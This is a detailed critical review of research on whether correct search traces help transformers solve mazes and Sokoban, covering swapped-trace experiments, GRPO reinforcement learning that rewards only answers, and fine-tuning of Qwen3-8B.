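
The May 2025 version of *Beyond Semantics* mainly compares models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes. Their plan accuracy on new mazes, in percent, was:

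| Test mazes | Solution-only | Normal | Swapped | Swapped, second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 4.0 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 41.5 |
| Kruskal | 2.1 | 49.7 | 51.9 | 42.2 |
| Depth-first | 2.8 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0.0 | 2.5 | 26.0 | 31.3 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

On Wilson mazes, the first swapped model solved 51.6 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for the normal model and 4.0 percent for the solution-only model. A score near 50 percent on 1,000 mazes is uncertain by about three points either way, so this test doesn't show a difference between the normal and swapped models. The swapped model beat the solution-only model by more than 47 points, contrary to the expectation that it would do no better. On the cave-like Drunkard's Walk mazes, the swapped model solved 26.0 percent and the normal model solved 2.5 percent.

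For the model in the last column, Stechly and colleagues shuffled the same traces with a different random seed and trained again. It should make no difference which irrelevant trace a maze receives, yet the second swapped model scored ten percentage points lower on Wilson mazes than the first. The researchers point out that it still beat the normal model on depth-first and Drunkard's Walk mazes, but it lost to the normal model by about eight points on both Wilson and Kruskal mazes. The column is most useful as a measure of noise. If two runs that differ only in an irrelevant shuffle can end ten points apart, a gap of that size between a single normal run and a single swapped run is weak evidence of a real difference.

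With 500,000 Wilson mazes, the swapped model rose to 70.3 percent and the normal model fell to 31.9 percent. Stechly and colleagues concluded from this that correct traces can be "an albatross" for a model's performance. But the normal model should have improved, because the larger run had ten times as many different mazes and, going by the step counts, about twice as many training examples in total (1.6 million against some 750,000). A normal model that gets worse with more data of the same kind has probably not finished learning, or something went wrong in its training. By September 2025, Palod and colleagues had a normal model, also trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes, that solved 80 percent. The low score was therefore particular to one training run and is weak evidence about the effect of correct traces.

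Training on 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes gave the opposite result. The normal model solved 47.0 percent of new mazes of the same kind, and the swapped model solved 23.4 percent. The swapped model also did worse on Wilson mazes (6.8 percent against 28.5) and Kruskal mazes (8.6 against 31.7). It did slightly better on depth-first mazes (14.3 against 12.0) and much better on Drunkard's Walk mazes (60.9 against 44.3). Stechly and colleagues present this as similar to the Wilson result because the swapped model won on two kinds of unfamiliar maze. But matching traces doubled the score on the kind of maze both models trained on, as one would expect if the content of a trace matters.

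They also tried Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, using Lehnert and colleagues' procedure to make 50,000 puzzles on a 7 by 7 grid with two boxes and two extra wall cells. Each line of a Sokoban trace gives the positions of the worker and both boxes before the two costs, as in `create worker x y box a b box c d cG cH`. The heuristic h is the sum of the Manhattan distances from the boxes to the marked squares, using whichever of the two possible pairings gives the smaller total. The test puzzles all needed plans longer than the training average. The solution-only model solved 18.1 percent of them, the swapped model 2.3 percent and the normal model 1.1 percent. None of the normal model's solutions followed a valid trace.

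The paper cites Sokoban as further support, since correct traces again did no better than swapped ones. This support is weak because neither model trained on traces had learned the task, and two models that fail will score about the same whichever traces they were trained on. Both kinds of trace did, however, make a model much worse than training without traces. Lehnert and colleagues' normal models solved about nine in ten puzzles generated by the same procedure, though on an easier test set, so the problem was probably this particular training run rather than Sokoban traces in general.

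### The 2026 version

In the version published in 2026, all the main models learned from 500,000 mazes. The models trained on Wilson mazes scored, in percent:

| Test mazes | Solution-only | Normal | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

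On the three loop-free kinds, the swapped model is ahead on two and behind on one, never by more than 3.4 points. With 1,000 test mazes, that is about the smallest difference the test can detect, and it is well below the ten-point difference that reshuffling alone produced a year earlier. "Equal" is therefore a fair description. The result is remarkable because training on traces from unrelated mazes raised the score 73 points above the solution-only model's 10.0 percent.

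For Searchformer-style mazes, Stechly and colleagues did the most to check whether their results would repeat. They trained the normal and the swapped model a second time from different random weights, and trained another swapped model on a different shuffle of the traces:

| Test mazes | Normal, first and second weights | Swapped, first and second weights | Swapped, new shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
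| Wilson | 40.8, 43.3 | 45.8, 48.5 | 42.8 |
| Kruskal | 44.6, 44.3 | 51.0, 54.9 | 49.6 |
| Depth-first | 19.9, 20.6 | 29.0, 30.7 | 28.8 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1, 66.3 | 95.4, 87.8 | 92.5 |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2, 64.9 | 89.1, 86.8 | 86.4 |

On Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped models solved between 86.4 and 89.1 percent, and the normal models solved 56.2 and 64.9 percent. The worst swapped run therefore beat the best normal run by 21.5 points, and the smallest gap on Drunkard's Walk mazes was also 21.5 points. On Wilson mazes the ranges overlap. Stechly and colleagues call the results "statistically robust", which is a strong claim to base on two runs of one model and three of the other. Still, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 20 points between every swapped run and every normal run on the Searchformer-style and Drunkard's Walk mazes.

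Only the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes have repeat runs, so the equality on Wilson mazes rests on one run of each model. The only solution-only model in these results was trained on Wilson mazes, which have no loops, so it is unknown how much, if anything, an unrelated trace adds on mazes with loops.

### The two versions side by side

The table below gives each model's plan accuracy on new problems of the kind it trained on (for Sokoban, longer ones than average). Multiple scores are from separate runs.

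| Training set | Version | Solution-only | Normal | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Wilson | May 2025 | 4.0 | 50.1 | 51.6, 41.5 |
| 500,000 Wilson | May 2025 | 3.3 | 31.9 | 70.3 |
| 500,000 Wilson | 2026 | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| 50,000 Searchformer-style | May 2025 | none | 47.0 | 23.4 |
| 500,000 Searchformer-style | 2026 | none | 56.2, 64.9 | 89.1, 86.8, 86.4 |
| 50,000 Sokoban | May 2025 | 18.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

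The versions differ mainly in the results for models trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes, which trained for 200,000 steps in the first version and 250,000 in the second. The normal model's score rose from 31.9 to 79.9 percent and the swapped model's from 70.3 to 83.3, so the gap between them shrank from 38 points to 3. The original gap was the first version's most dramatic result and the one behind the remark about an albatross. The extra training is modest for such a jump, and something else in the set-up may also have changed. The 2026 version's main results also no longer include Sokoban or the set of 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes, where the swapped model did worse than the normal one.

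The shrinking gap suggests that swapped models learn sooner. If so, the size of their lead depends on when training stops. Stechly and colleagues stopped every 500,000-maze model in the 2026 version after the same number of steps. That is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the normal Searchformer-style models, at 56 and 65 percent, had finished learning. They may have been at the same stage as the normal Wilson model in May 2025.

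Data size also seems to matter, at least on mazes with loops. The swapped model solved half as many Searchformer-style mazes as the normal model when both were trained on 50,000 mazes, but about 1.5 times as many when both were trained on 500,000. Lehnert and colleagues found something similar for solution-only models, which came closer to normal models as the training set grew. Like them, a swapped model has to learn to plan without help from the trace, so it would make sense if it needed more mazes. But on Wilson mazes, the first swapped model already matched the normal model with 50,000 training mazes, and the comparison across sizes mixes results from two versions of the paper that used different amounts of training.

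The abstract of the 2026 version describes the performance of the two kinds of model as "largely comparable". That fits the Wilson results but is an odd summary of the whole table, in which the swapped model's score ranges from half to more than twice the normal model's.

According to the abstract, swapped models also generalize better to out-of-distribution tasks. The evidence for this comes mostly from Drunkard's Walk mazes. Among models trained from scratch, and before any reinforcement learning, the swapped model beat the corresponding normal model on these mazes in every comparison in both versions, by 12 to 33 points. It also won all but one comparison on depth-first mazes. Results on Kruskal mazes are mixed, and none of these from-scratch models trained on Wilson mazes solved more than 0.4 percent of the Searchformer-style mazes.

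Almost all the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes did better on Drunkard's Walk mazes than on new mazes of their own kind, so the Drunkard's Walk set is not simply harder. Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, solved 14.5 percent of it before any training on mazes, but no more than 1.5 percent of any other set. Drunkard's Walk mazes are caves with large open areas, which offer many legal routes to the goal, and a plan counts even if it is not the shortest. The normal models were tested on the same mazes under the same rule, so the swapped models' lead is real. But it may reflect an ability to handle open space, which seems to cause trouble for a model that has only learned to search corridors, more than an ability to handle new problems in general. More training data does not always help either. The swapped models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes solved 26.0 and 31.3 percent of the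 Drunkard's Walk set, while those trained on 500,000 solved 12.9 and 11.7 percent.

### How the swapped traces fail the checker

Every trace from the swapped models failed the checker, usually at the first cell. The checker begins with the maze's true start on its open list, but the model's trace begins somewhere else. In the example above, the line `close 0 2 c0 c4` fails because (0,2) is not on the list. If maze B had started at (2,1) instead, the trace would have failed for entering one of maze A's walls.

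For the swapped Wilson model, 59.4 percent of responses fail because they close a cell that is not on the open list, 30.5 percent because they enter a wall, and 10.1 percent because a line is malformed. For the swapped Searchformer-style model, the figures are 61.4, 34.1 and 4.5 percent. Every response fails before any later error can occur, such as closing a cell twice or writing a plan that does not match a legal search.

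A validity of zero is expected for these models. They learned to write traces without regard to the maze, and a trace that starts in an arbitrary cell of a 30 by 30 grid will almost never start in the right one. The result still confirms that the models didn't recover the correct traces from the shuffled data.

The error counts show only that a swapped model's trace does not fit the maze in the prompt, though Stechly and colleagues take them to confirm that the model writes the trace of a different maze. The trace could be a legal search of some imaginary maze, or it could contain steps that would be illegal in any maze. A program could test this without a map by checking that each new cell is next to the last closed one and that the trace closes only cells it has already created.

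The swapped models write better-formed text than the normal models. Malformed lines spoil the normal Wilson model's responses more than three times as often as the swapped Wilson model's, and the normal Searchformer-style model's about seven times as often as its swapped counterpart's. This is probably because a normal model's trace depends on the maze, so an unfamiliar maze can disrupt it, while a swapped model can write the same sort of trace for any prompt. Palod and colleagues saw a normal model write up to its token limit on open grids without producing a valid plan. Some of the swapped models' advantage may come simply from reaching the plan more often.

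### Partly swapped data

Stechly and colleagues tested whether a mixture of matching and foreign traces works as well as either kind alone, as it should if relevance makes no difference. They used 50,000 Wilson mazes and gave foreign traces to only a share of them. Plan accuracy followed what they describe as a U-shaped curve. It falls when a small share of the traces is swapped, but beyond a certain point it rises again, until the fully swapped model matches or beats the normal one. Validity falls steadily as the share of swapped traces grows. They conclude that the consistency of the traces, not their correctness, improves accuracy.

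The paper prints scores for three of the mixtures. Multiplying plan accuracy by validity gives the last two columns, which split the correct plans by the trace that came before them. All figures are for Wilson mazes, in percent:

| Traces swapped | Plan accuracy | Validity among correct plans | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64.7 | 84.9 | 54.9 | 9.8 |
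| 50 | 61.8 | 81.2 | 50.2 | 11.6 |
| 75 | 60.0 | 30.3 | 18.2 | 41.8 |

Accuracy hardly changes from row to row, but the share of correct plans that follow a valid trace does. With half of the traces swapped, four in five correct plans still follow a valid trace. With three quarters swapped, seven in ten follow an invalid one. The change between those two rows is abrupt, as if the model had switched to a different way of finding the plan.

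The evidence for the curve itself is weaker. On Wilson mazes, accuracy is still falling when 75 percent of the traces are swapped, so the whole recovery has to happen between 75 and 100 percent. The three mixtures' scores on these mazes are within five points of one another and come from one run each, and changing only the shuffle had moved an earlier model's score by ten points. The dip is deeper on Kruskal mazes, where accuracy falls from 67.9 percent with a quarter of the traces swapped to 56.7 with half, and is 58.0 with three quarters. The normal model at the left end of the curve must also be better than the one in the May 2025 version, which solved 50.1 percent of Wilson mazes, less than any of the mixtures.

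If the U is real, it is reasonable to say that the mixtures lack consistency, in the sense that their traces do not all bear the same relation to their mazes. A model trained only on matching traces can learn to read the plan off the trace, and a model trained only on traces from other mazes can learn to ignore the trace. A model trained on a mixture has to learn both from fewer examples of each, and also work out which one applies. That would produce a dip even if matching traces were very useful, so the dip is not evidence that correctness is unimportant. A simple control would be to add a token to each prompt that marks whether the trace matches. If the dip disappeared, the conflict between the two kinds of example would be the cause.

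### What the swap reveals about normal models

Stechly and colleagues conclude from the swapped models that traces in general raise accuracy, but that the increase has nothing to do with the meaning a reader would find in them. This must be right for the swapped models, because their traces contain no information about the maze, though it doesn't explain why such traces help at all. But a normal model could reach a similar score in a different way, and might still depend on what its trace contains.

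The published figures suggest that it does. The first normal model wrote invalid traces for at least 491 of the 1,000 Searchformer-style test mazes, and it solved at most 22 percent of those mazes. The first swapped model failed on only 109. If both models faced the same test set, the swapped model solved at least 78 percent of the mazes on which the normal model's trace was invalid, even if all 109 of its failures were among them.

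So these mazes were not too hard for a network of this size with this training set, yet the normal model failed on more than three quarters of them. That weakens the suspicion that easy mazes explain the link between valid traces and correct plans. It doesn't rule this out, because a maze that requires a long search can be harder than usual for a model that has to write the search out but not for one that doesn't. Some of the failures also come from malformed traces that never lead to a plan. Under either explanation, what the normal model writes in its trace affects whether it finds the plan.

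An intervention at test time would show more directly whether a normally trained model relies on the trace. A researcher could give the model maze A followed by the complete trace of maze B, and let it write the plan. If the plan solved maze A, the model would have found the route without the trace, but if it followed B's route or solved neither maze, the model would have been relying on the trace. Training on swapped traces cannot replace this test, because relying on those traces would not have helped the model during training.

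All these maze results come from a single group. The study closest to an outside check, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), shares two authors with the maze paper and trained small transformers on synthetic school arithmetic instead. Its models trained on swapped traces kept up with the normal model on short problems but fell far behind on longer ones.

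## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer

Every maze model so far learned by copying text that researchers had prepared. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 are also trained on their own responses, with a program rewarding those that end in a correct answer. A swapped model wrote irrelevant traces because its training text contained nothing else, but this further training makes any text that tends to precede correct plans more likely. It might therefore repair invalid traces if valid ones help the model find the plan, but otherwise nothing in the reward keeps traces valid. Stechly and colleagues trained both normal and swapped models this way.

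### How GRPO works

They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of responses to one problem, drawing tokens at random so that the responses differ. A program gives response i a reward rᵢ, here 1 if the plan is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

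Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result is the response's advantage. Training makes every token in the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each token's weight in the update is the advantage divided by the length of the response. To limit how much the model changes, training drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in one round, and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

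Suppose a model writes four responses to the nine-cell maze from the worked example:

| Response | Trace | Plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the correct 14 lines | correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | the same lines, plus `create 1 1 c1 c2` after the start closes | correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | the correct 14 lines | goes right, then up through a wall | 0 | −1 |
| D | the first 12 lines | stops one cell short of the goal | 0 | −1 |

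The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1. Response B puts a wall cell on the open list, and GRPO reinforces that line as strongly as the valid lines around it. The reinforcement is only slightly weaker than in A, because B is one line longer. GRPO also makes the flawless trace in C less likely, because the plan after it is wrong. Where B diverges from the others, A, C and D all continue with `create 2 0`. Only one of those three succeeded, so the group as a whole makes the correct line less likely and the illegal one more likely. Over many groups, these chance effects should average out, provided that valid traces lead to correct plans more often than invalid ones.

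A success has a larger advantage when fewer responses in the group succeed. If A had failed too, B's advantage would be 1.73 and the others' −0.58. In a group of 16, a lone success has an advantage of 3.87, but if 15 responses succeed, each of them has an advantage of 0.26. If all the responses succeed, or all fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO treats a whole response as a single choice, because every token gets the same advantage, and so doesn't identify which steps contributed to success. The paper shows that with 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO's objective reduces to repeated fine-tuning on the model's own responses, sorted into right and wrong. On Countdown and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this kind of fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* also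 describes a version of GRPO that scores every step. For mazes, the trace checker could provide those scores with very little computation, but Stechly and colleagues report only results from rewarding the answer.

### Results on the mazes

They started from the models trained on 500,000 mazes and gave each one 10,000 new mazes of the kind it already knew. The model wrote 16 responses per maze, with a batch size of 256. The table gives results at the start and at training checkpoints 70 and 140, on test mazes of the same kind, in percent:

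| Model | Measure | Start | 70 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Wilson | Plan accuracy | 79.9 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| | Validity among correct plans | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Swapped, Wilson | Plan accuracy | 83.3 | 93.4 | 99.5 |
| Normal, Searchformer-style | Plan accuracy | 56.2 | 82.4 | 89.1 |
| | Validity among correct plans | 81.1 | 65.3 | 43.4 |
| Swapped, Searchformer-style | Plan accuracy | 89.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 |

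The swapped models ended close to perfect without ever writing a valid trace. On Wilson mazes, the swapped model's lead over the normal model grew from 3 points to 10. On depth-first mazes, it went from slightly behind to almost 20 points ahead (81.9 percent against 62.4). On Searchformer-style mazes, its lead shrank from 33 points to 9. Neither Wilson model learned to handle loops through GRPO. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, the swapped model reached 14.4 percent and the normal model stayed at zero.

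These figures come from one GRPO run per model. Stechly and colleagues report no GRPO run for a solution-only model, so it is unknown whether a model needs any trace to reach 99 percent this way.

After GRPO, the normal Wilson model's trace validity among correct plans rose on all three loop-free test sets, most clearly on depth-first mazes, from 87.4 to 92.9 percent. The claim in the paper's abstract that accuracy improved without "any improvements in trace validity" is therefore too strong. The statement in the body that GRPO does not consistently improve validity is more accurate. However, the body understates the fall in validity for the Searchformer-style model, giving the final range as the mid-50s when the table shows 43 to 52 percent.

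The two normal models moved in opposite directions, so the experiment shows that rewarding answers does not reliably repair traces. It doesn't show that such training always degrades them. Multiplying accuracy by validity makes the contrast plainer. In percent of all responses to mazes of the model's own kind:

| Normal model | Correct plan after | Start | 70 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | a valid trace | 77.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
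| | an invalid trace | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Searchformer-style | a valid trace | 45.6 | 53.8 | 38.7 |
| | an invalid trace | 10.6 | 28.6 | 50.4 |

All of the Wilson model's improvement came from responses with valid traces. The Searchformer-style model gained successes with both valid and invalid traces up to checkpoint 70. After that, its successes with valid traces fell by 15 points, while those with invalid traces rose by 22 points.

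After GRPO, an invalid trace was also no longer a sign that the model's plan was wrong. Before GRPO, about a fifth of its invalid traces on Searchformer-style mazes led to a correct plan. At checkpoint 140, the share was between 82 and 85 percent, based on the published totals. The correlation between trace validity and plan correctness on these mazes fell from between 0.69 and 0.81 to between 0.15 and 0.28. Stechly and colleagues claimed that validity and correctness were loosely related in their normal models. That claim is wrong for the models before GRPO, but it is accurate for this model after GRPO.

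Over all five test sets, the share of this model's responses with malformed lines fell from 31 to 22 percent, while the share whose traces first went wrong by closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18 to 40 percent. A model that left out `create` lines would make the second mistake. It would also write shorter responses, and GRPO reinforces each token of a short correct response more strongly than each token of a long one. Su and colleagues had already found that traces with missing lines can work as well as complete ones. Stechly and colleagues do not report how trace length changed during GRPO, so it is only a guess that the model learned to skip lines.

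### Starting from partly swapped traces

Stechly and colleagues also ran GRPO on the three models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with a share of the traces swapped. These runs help because all three models saw the same kind of maze and differ only in how many foreign traces they learned from. The figures below are for Wilson mazes, in percent of all responses, from the start to checkpoint 140:

| Traces swapped | Plan accuracy | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace |
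|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64.7 → 82.5 | 54.9 → 75.8 | 9.8 → 6.7 |
| 50 | 61.8 → 87.9 | 50.2 → 64.7 | 11.6 → 23.2 |
| 75 | 60.0 → 91.2 | 18.2 → 12.0 | 41.8 → 79.2 |

When a quarter of the training traces were swapped, GRPO raised the share of correct plans with valid traces from 84.9 to 91.9 percent, but when three quarters were swapped, it lowered that share from 30.3 to 13.2 percent. The model trained with half the traces swapped produced more correct plans with valid traces until checkpoint 70, after which all of its improvement came with invalid traces. Trace validity can therefore fall on loop-free mazes too, at least in a model that has learned a second way to reach the plan.

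The order of the three models also reversed. The one with the fewest foreign traces started with the highest accuracy and finished with the lowest. These are again single runs, but like the results for the fully swapped models, they suggest that GRPO is good at improving whatever a model does when it ignores the trace.

### A theorem that predicts the opposite

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a mathematical argument that GRPO should improve reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance of a correct answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after incorrect reasoning. If the group is large and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, the average advantages are:

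correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

As long as α is greater than β, training on average makes responses with correct reasoning more likely and responses with incorrect reasoning less likely. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises steadily. They also expect β to fall during training because the model makes fewer lucky guesses.

The normal Searchformer-style model easily meets the main condition. Pooled over the five test sets, it starts with p = 0.40, α = 0.97 and β = 0.10, which gives an average advantage of about 1.06 for valid traces and −0.70 for invalid ones. Yet p rose from 0.40 to 0.42 and then fell to 0.33, while β rose to 0.34 and then 0.53. In the normal Wilson model, p rose from 0.43 to 0.48, as the theorem predicts.

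The theorem is about averages. Invalid traces have a negative average advantage because most of them end in failure, but those that end in a correct plan have the same positive advantage as a valid trace in the same group. If GRPO simply multiplied the probability of all successful responses to a maze by the same factor, failures would become rarer and p would rise, but the ratio of valid to invalid successes on that maze wouldn't change. A theorem about p therefore doesn't imply that the correct answers come to have better reasoning behind them.

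Even this explanation doesn't account for the Searchformer-style model, whose successes with valid traces became less common in absolute terms. Training may have favoured successes with invalid traces because they came mostly from mazes the model seldom solved, where a single success has a large advantage, or because they were shorter. Small changes to the weights may also have easily damaged the 1,500-token traces, and the reward may not have corrected the damage once the plan no longer depended on the trace.

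Wen and colleagues support their theorem with tests of pretrained language models on competition mathematics. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answer rewards with the model it started from, and counted a correct answer as a success only if a judge model also accepted the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model did better at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024.

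Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, tracked the share of correct answers that follow flawed reasoning. Using a language model as judge, they found flaws in 20 to 40 percent of the correct responses of three existing models. They then trained one of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on answer rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct responses stayed near 30 percent, which is closer to the constant-ratio picture. When they instead scored correct answers with flawed reasoning as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on a competition test. Although the task is different, this is evidence against Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that enforcing the meaning of a trace is unnecessary if performance is the goal.

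### Coherent steps in school mathematics

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), from the same Arizona State group, extended the question about traces to word problems. They trained the pretrained Qwen-2.5-0.5B with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, with five responses per problem. Because no program can check the reasoning in such responses, they had GPT-4o translate each one into formal logic and look for false premises, false rules, arithmetic errors and badly formatted answers. For example, if 80 students like basketball, 60 like chess and 40 like both, a response that gives 140 as the number who like at least one has applied a false rule.

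They call a trace coherent if GPT-4o finds no such error in it. They use "valid" for a stronger property, that the reasoning as a whole is a sound derivation. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85 percent of its traces were coherent, compared with 0 percent for the model before training. On problems that both models solved, up to 96 percent of traces were coherent after training, which was higher than before. Samineni and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves local coherence "without necessarily producing valid or correct solutions".

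The experiment cannot support the second half of that sentence. They counted coherence only for responses with correct answers, so the results could not include a coherent trace that led to a wrong answer. They did not measure validity. The 0 percent also results from this counting rule, because the original model got all those problems wrong and its traces therefore counted as incoherent however good they were.

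The judge, GPT-4o, is also a problem. It agreed with human labels on 57.8 percent of a test set with 100 error-free responses and 25 for each of four types of error. A judge that never found an error would score 50 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from formatting errors, which disappear in the translation into logic. The fairest comparison in the study, on problems that both models solved, suggests that traces improved somewhat, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the judge is so weak.

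### When the task needs the steps

The Searchformer-style model's traces could lose validity because the task doesn't require valid ones, as results from the swapped models show. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task that requires intermediate steps. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point on one of them, and the model must name the last point on that chain. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in a single step for chains of every length.

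A one-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism provably learns to follow the chain one link at a time when only the final answer is rewarded, even though a model that wandered back and forth along the chain before reaching the end could earn nearly the same reward. The proof requires that enough training problems start close to the end of their chain. Without those easy cases, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

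So answer rewards can produce valid steps when the model has no other way to earn them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how often real tasks are like that. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on answer rewards for 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. To test whether the model used its trace, they cut the trace off after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace. If the two hardly differ, the model had settled on the answer before it began to write.

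This measure of dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended close to zero on 18. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the trace alone. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. Where at least one ended high, the model trained to reason first was 18 points more accurate.

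Yu and colleagues prevented much of the decline. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, they fine-tuned the model on traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Using 64 traces raised the dependence score after reinforcement learning from about 0.05 to 0.4, and larger sets also raised accuracy. Rewarding either property along with the answer also worked, without lowering accuracy.

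### Whether swapped traces stay irrelevant

GRPO removes the guarantee that a swapped model's trace carries no information about the maze. The model now learns from its own traces, and if an irrelevant-looking trace makes the right plan more likely for a particular maze, the reward will favour that trace for that maze. For example, a swapped model could learn to write traces that pass through cells on the route it needs, or to use certain coordinates as notes. The checker would reject all of these traces at the first illegal line, so they could have become useful to the model in a way no reader would recognize, even though validity is zero at checkpoint 140.

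Stechly and colleagues did not test for this. They could have cut the swapped models' traces short, as Yu and colleagues did, or trained a second network to predict the maze from the trace. They could also have given a model the trace it had written for another maze and checked whether it still found the plan. Other researchers have since tried this kind of exchange on language models trained with reinforcement learning.

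## Whether the result carries over to pretrained language models

The maze models trained from scratch are small and have learned only one task. They have learned `wall` and `close` only as symbols that follow certain patterns. A pretrained language model has already learned what the words in a trace mean, and it has learned from a vast amount of text that a worked solution is about the problem above it. If it is then trained on solutions to other problems, it has to unlearn this before it can ignore them, so swapped traces might harm it more. They might also have no effect, because a large pretrained model may be able to solve the task without writing any steps.

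Reasoning models also produce a different kind of trace. They write in ordinary language and learn partly from their own output, which may suit them better than a program's log. Stechly and colleagues did test a pretrained model, though they acknowledge that such models bring "major confounding factors" because outsiders don't know what the models learned from or how.

### Qwen3-8B on mazes

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, which has eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Training covered each maze about four times. The traces record A* in English sentences with a fixed form, so a program can still check them. For example, a `create` line becomes a sentence beginning "Adding Node with coordinates (16,15) in the open list". The plan is a list of coordinates.

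As before, there was a solution-only model, a normal model and a swapped model. The researchers also prompted the original model directly, without any fine-tuning. Plan accuracy, in percent, was:

| Test mazes | No fine-tuning | Solution-only | Normal | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first | 1.3 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
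| Drunkard's Walk | 14.5 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Stechly and colleagues call these results "largely consistent" with those from models trained from scratch. They note that the swapped model improved greatly on the original model, although none of its traces were valid. But the original model is the wrong baseline, because it had no training on mazes in this format. The solution-only model, trained on the same mazes and plans as the swapped model, did better than it on four of the five test sets.

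The from-scratch result was surprising because unrelated traces raised accuracy so far above training without traces. The next table shows how many points each kind of trace added to the solution-only score, using the 2026 models trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes for the from-scratch columns:

| Test mazes | From scratch, normal | From scratch, swapped | Qwen3-8B, normal | Qwen3-8B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
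| Wilson | +69.9 | +73.3 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| Kruskal | +76.3 | +78.1 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Depth-first | +54.0 | +52.6 | +21.1 | −1.6 |
| Drunkard's Walk | −0.1 | +11.6 | −8.1 | −23.4 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | +0.2 | +5.8 | +0.5 |

The benefit of unrelated traces did not carry over to Qwen3-8B. The solution-only model already solved nearly all Wilson and Kruskal mazes, so those results can't distinguish the three kinds of training. Depth-first mazes are more informative because the solution-only model failed on more than a fifth of them. Correct traces added 21 points on these mazes, while swapped traces added nothing. The normal model beat the swapped one on every test set, which would not be expected if the content of a trace made no difference.

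The results on Drunkard's Walk mazes also reverse the from-scratch pattern, in which swapped models did better than normal ones. The swapped Qwen3-8B scored 15 points lower than the normal one, and both did worse than the model that wrote no trace.

As in the earlier finding, a pretrained model can reach a correct plan after a trace that breaks the rules. The normal Qwen3-8B did this only on the two kinds of maze that allow loops. On the three loop-free test sets, all its correct plans followed valid traces. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, only 33.7 percent of its correct plans did, and about 35 percent of all its responses combined a correct plan with an invalid trace. On Searchformer-style mazes, only 6.6 percent of its correct plans followed a valid trace.

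Stechly and colleagues argue that a network that has learned an algorithm should generalize as the algorithm does. On loop-free mazes, this model nearly does. It lost almost no accuracy going from Wilson mazes to the long corridors of depth-first mazes, and every correct plan there had a valid trace. None of the models trained from scratch did both.

It is unclear why the solution-only model did so well. In a footnote, Stechly and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have trained on mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format. If so, a few hundred examples should have been enough to raise its score sharply, which would be easy to test. But Qwen3-8B is about twenty times as large as the from-scratch models, and a larger network may be better at finding routes. Training a network of the same size from random weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

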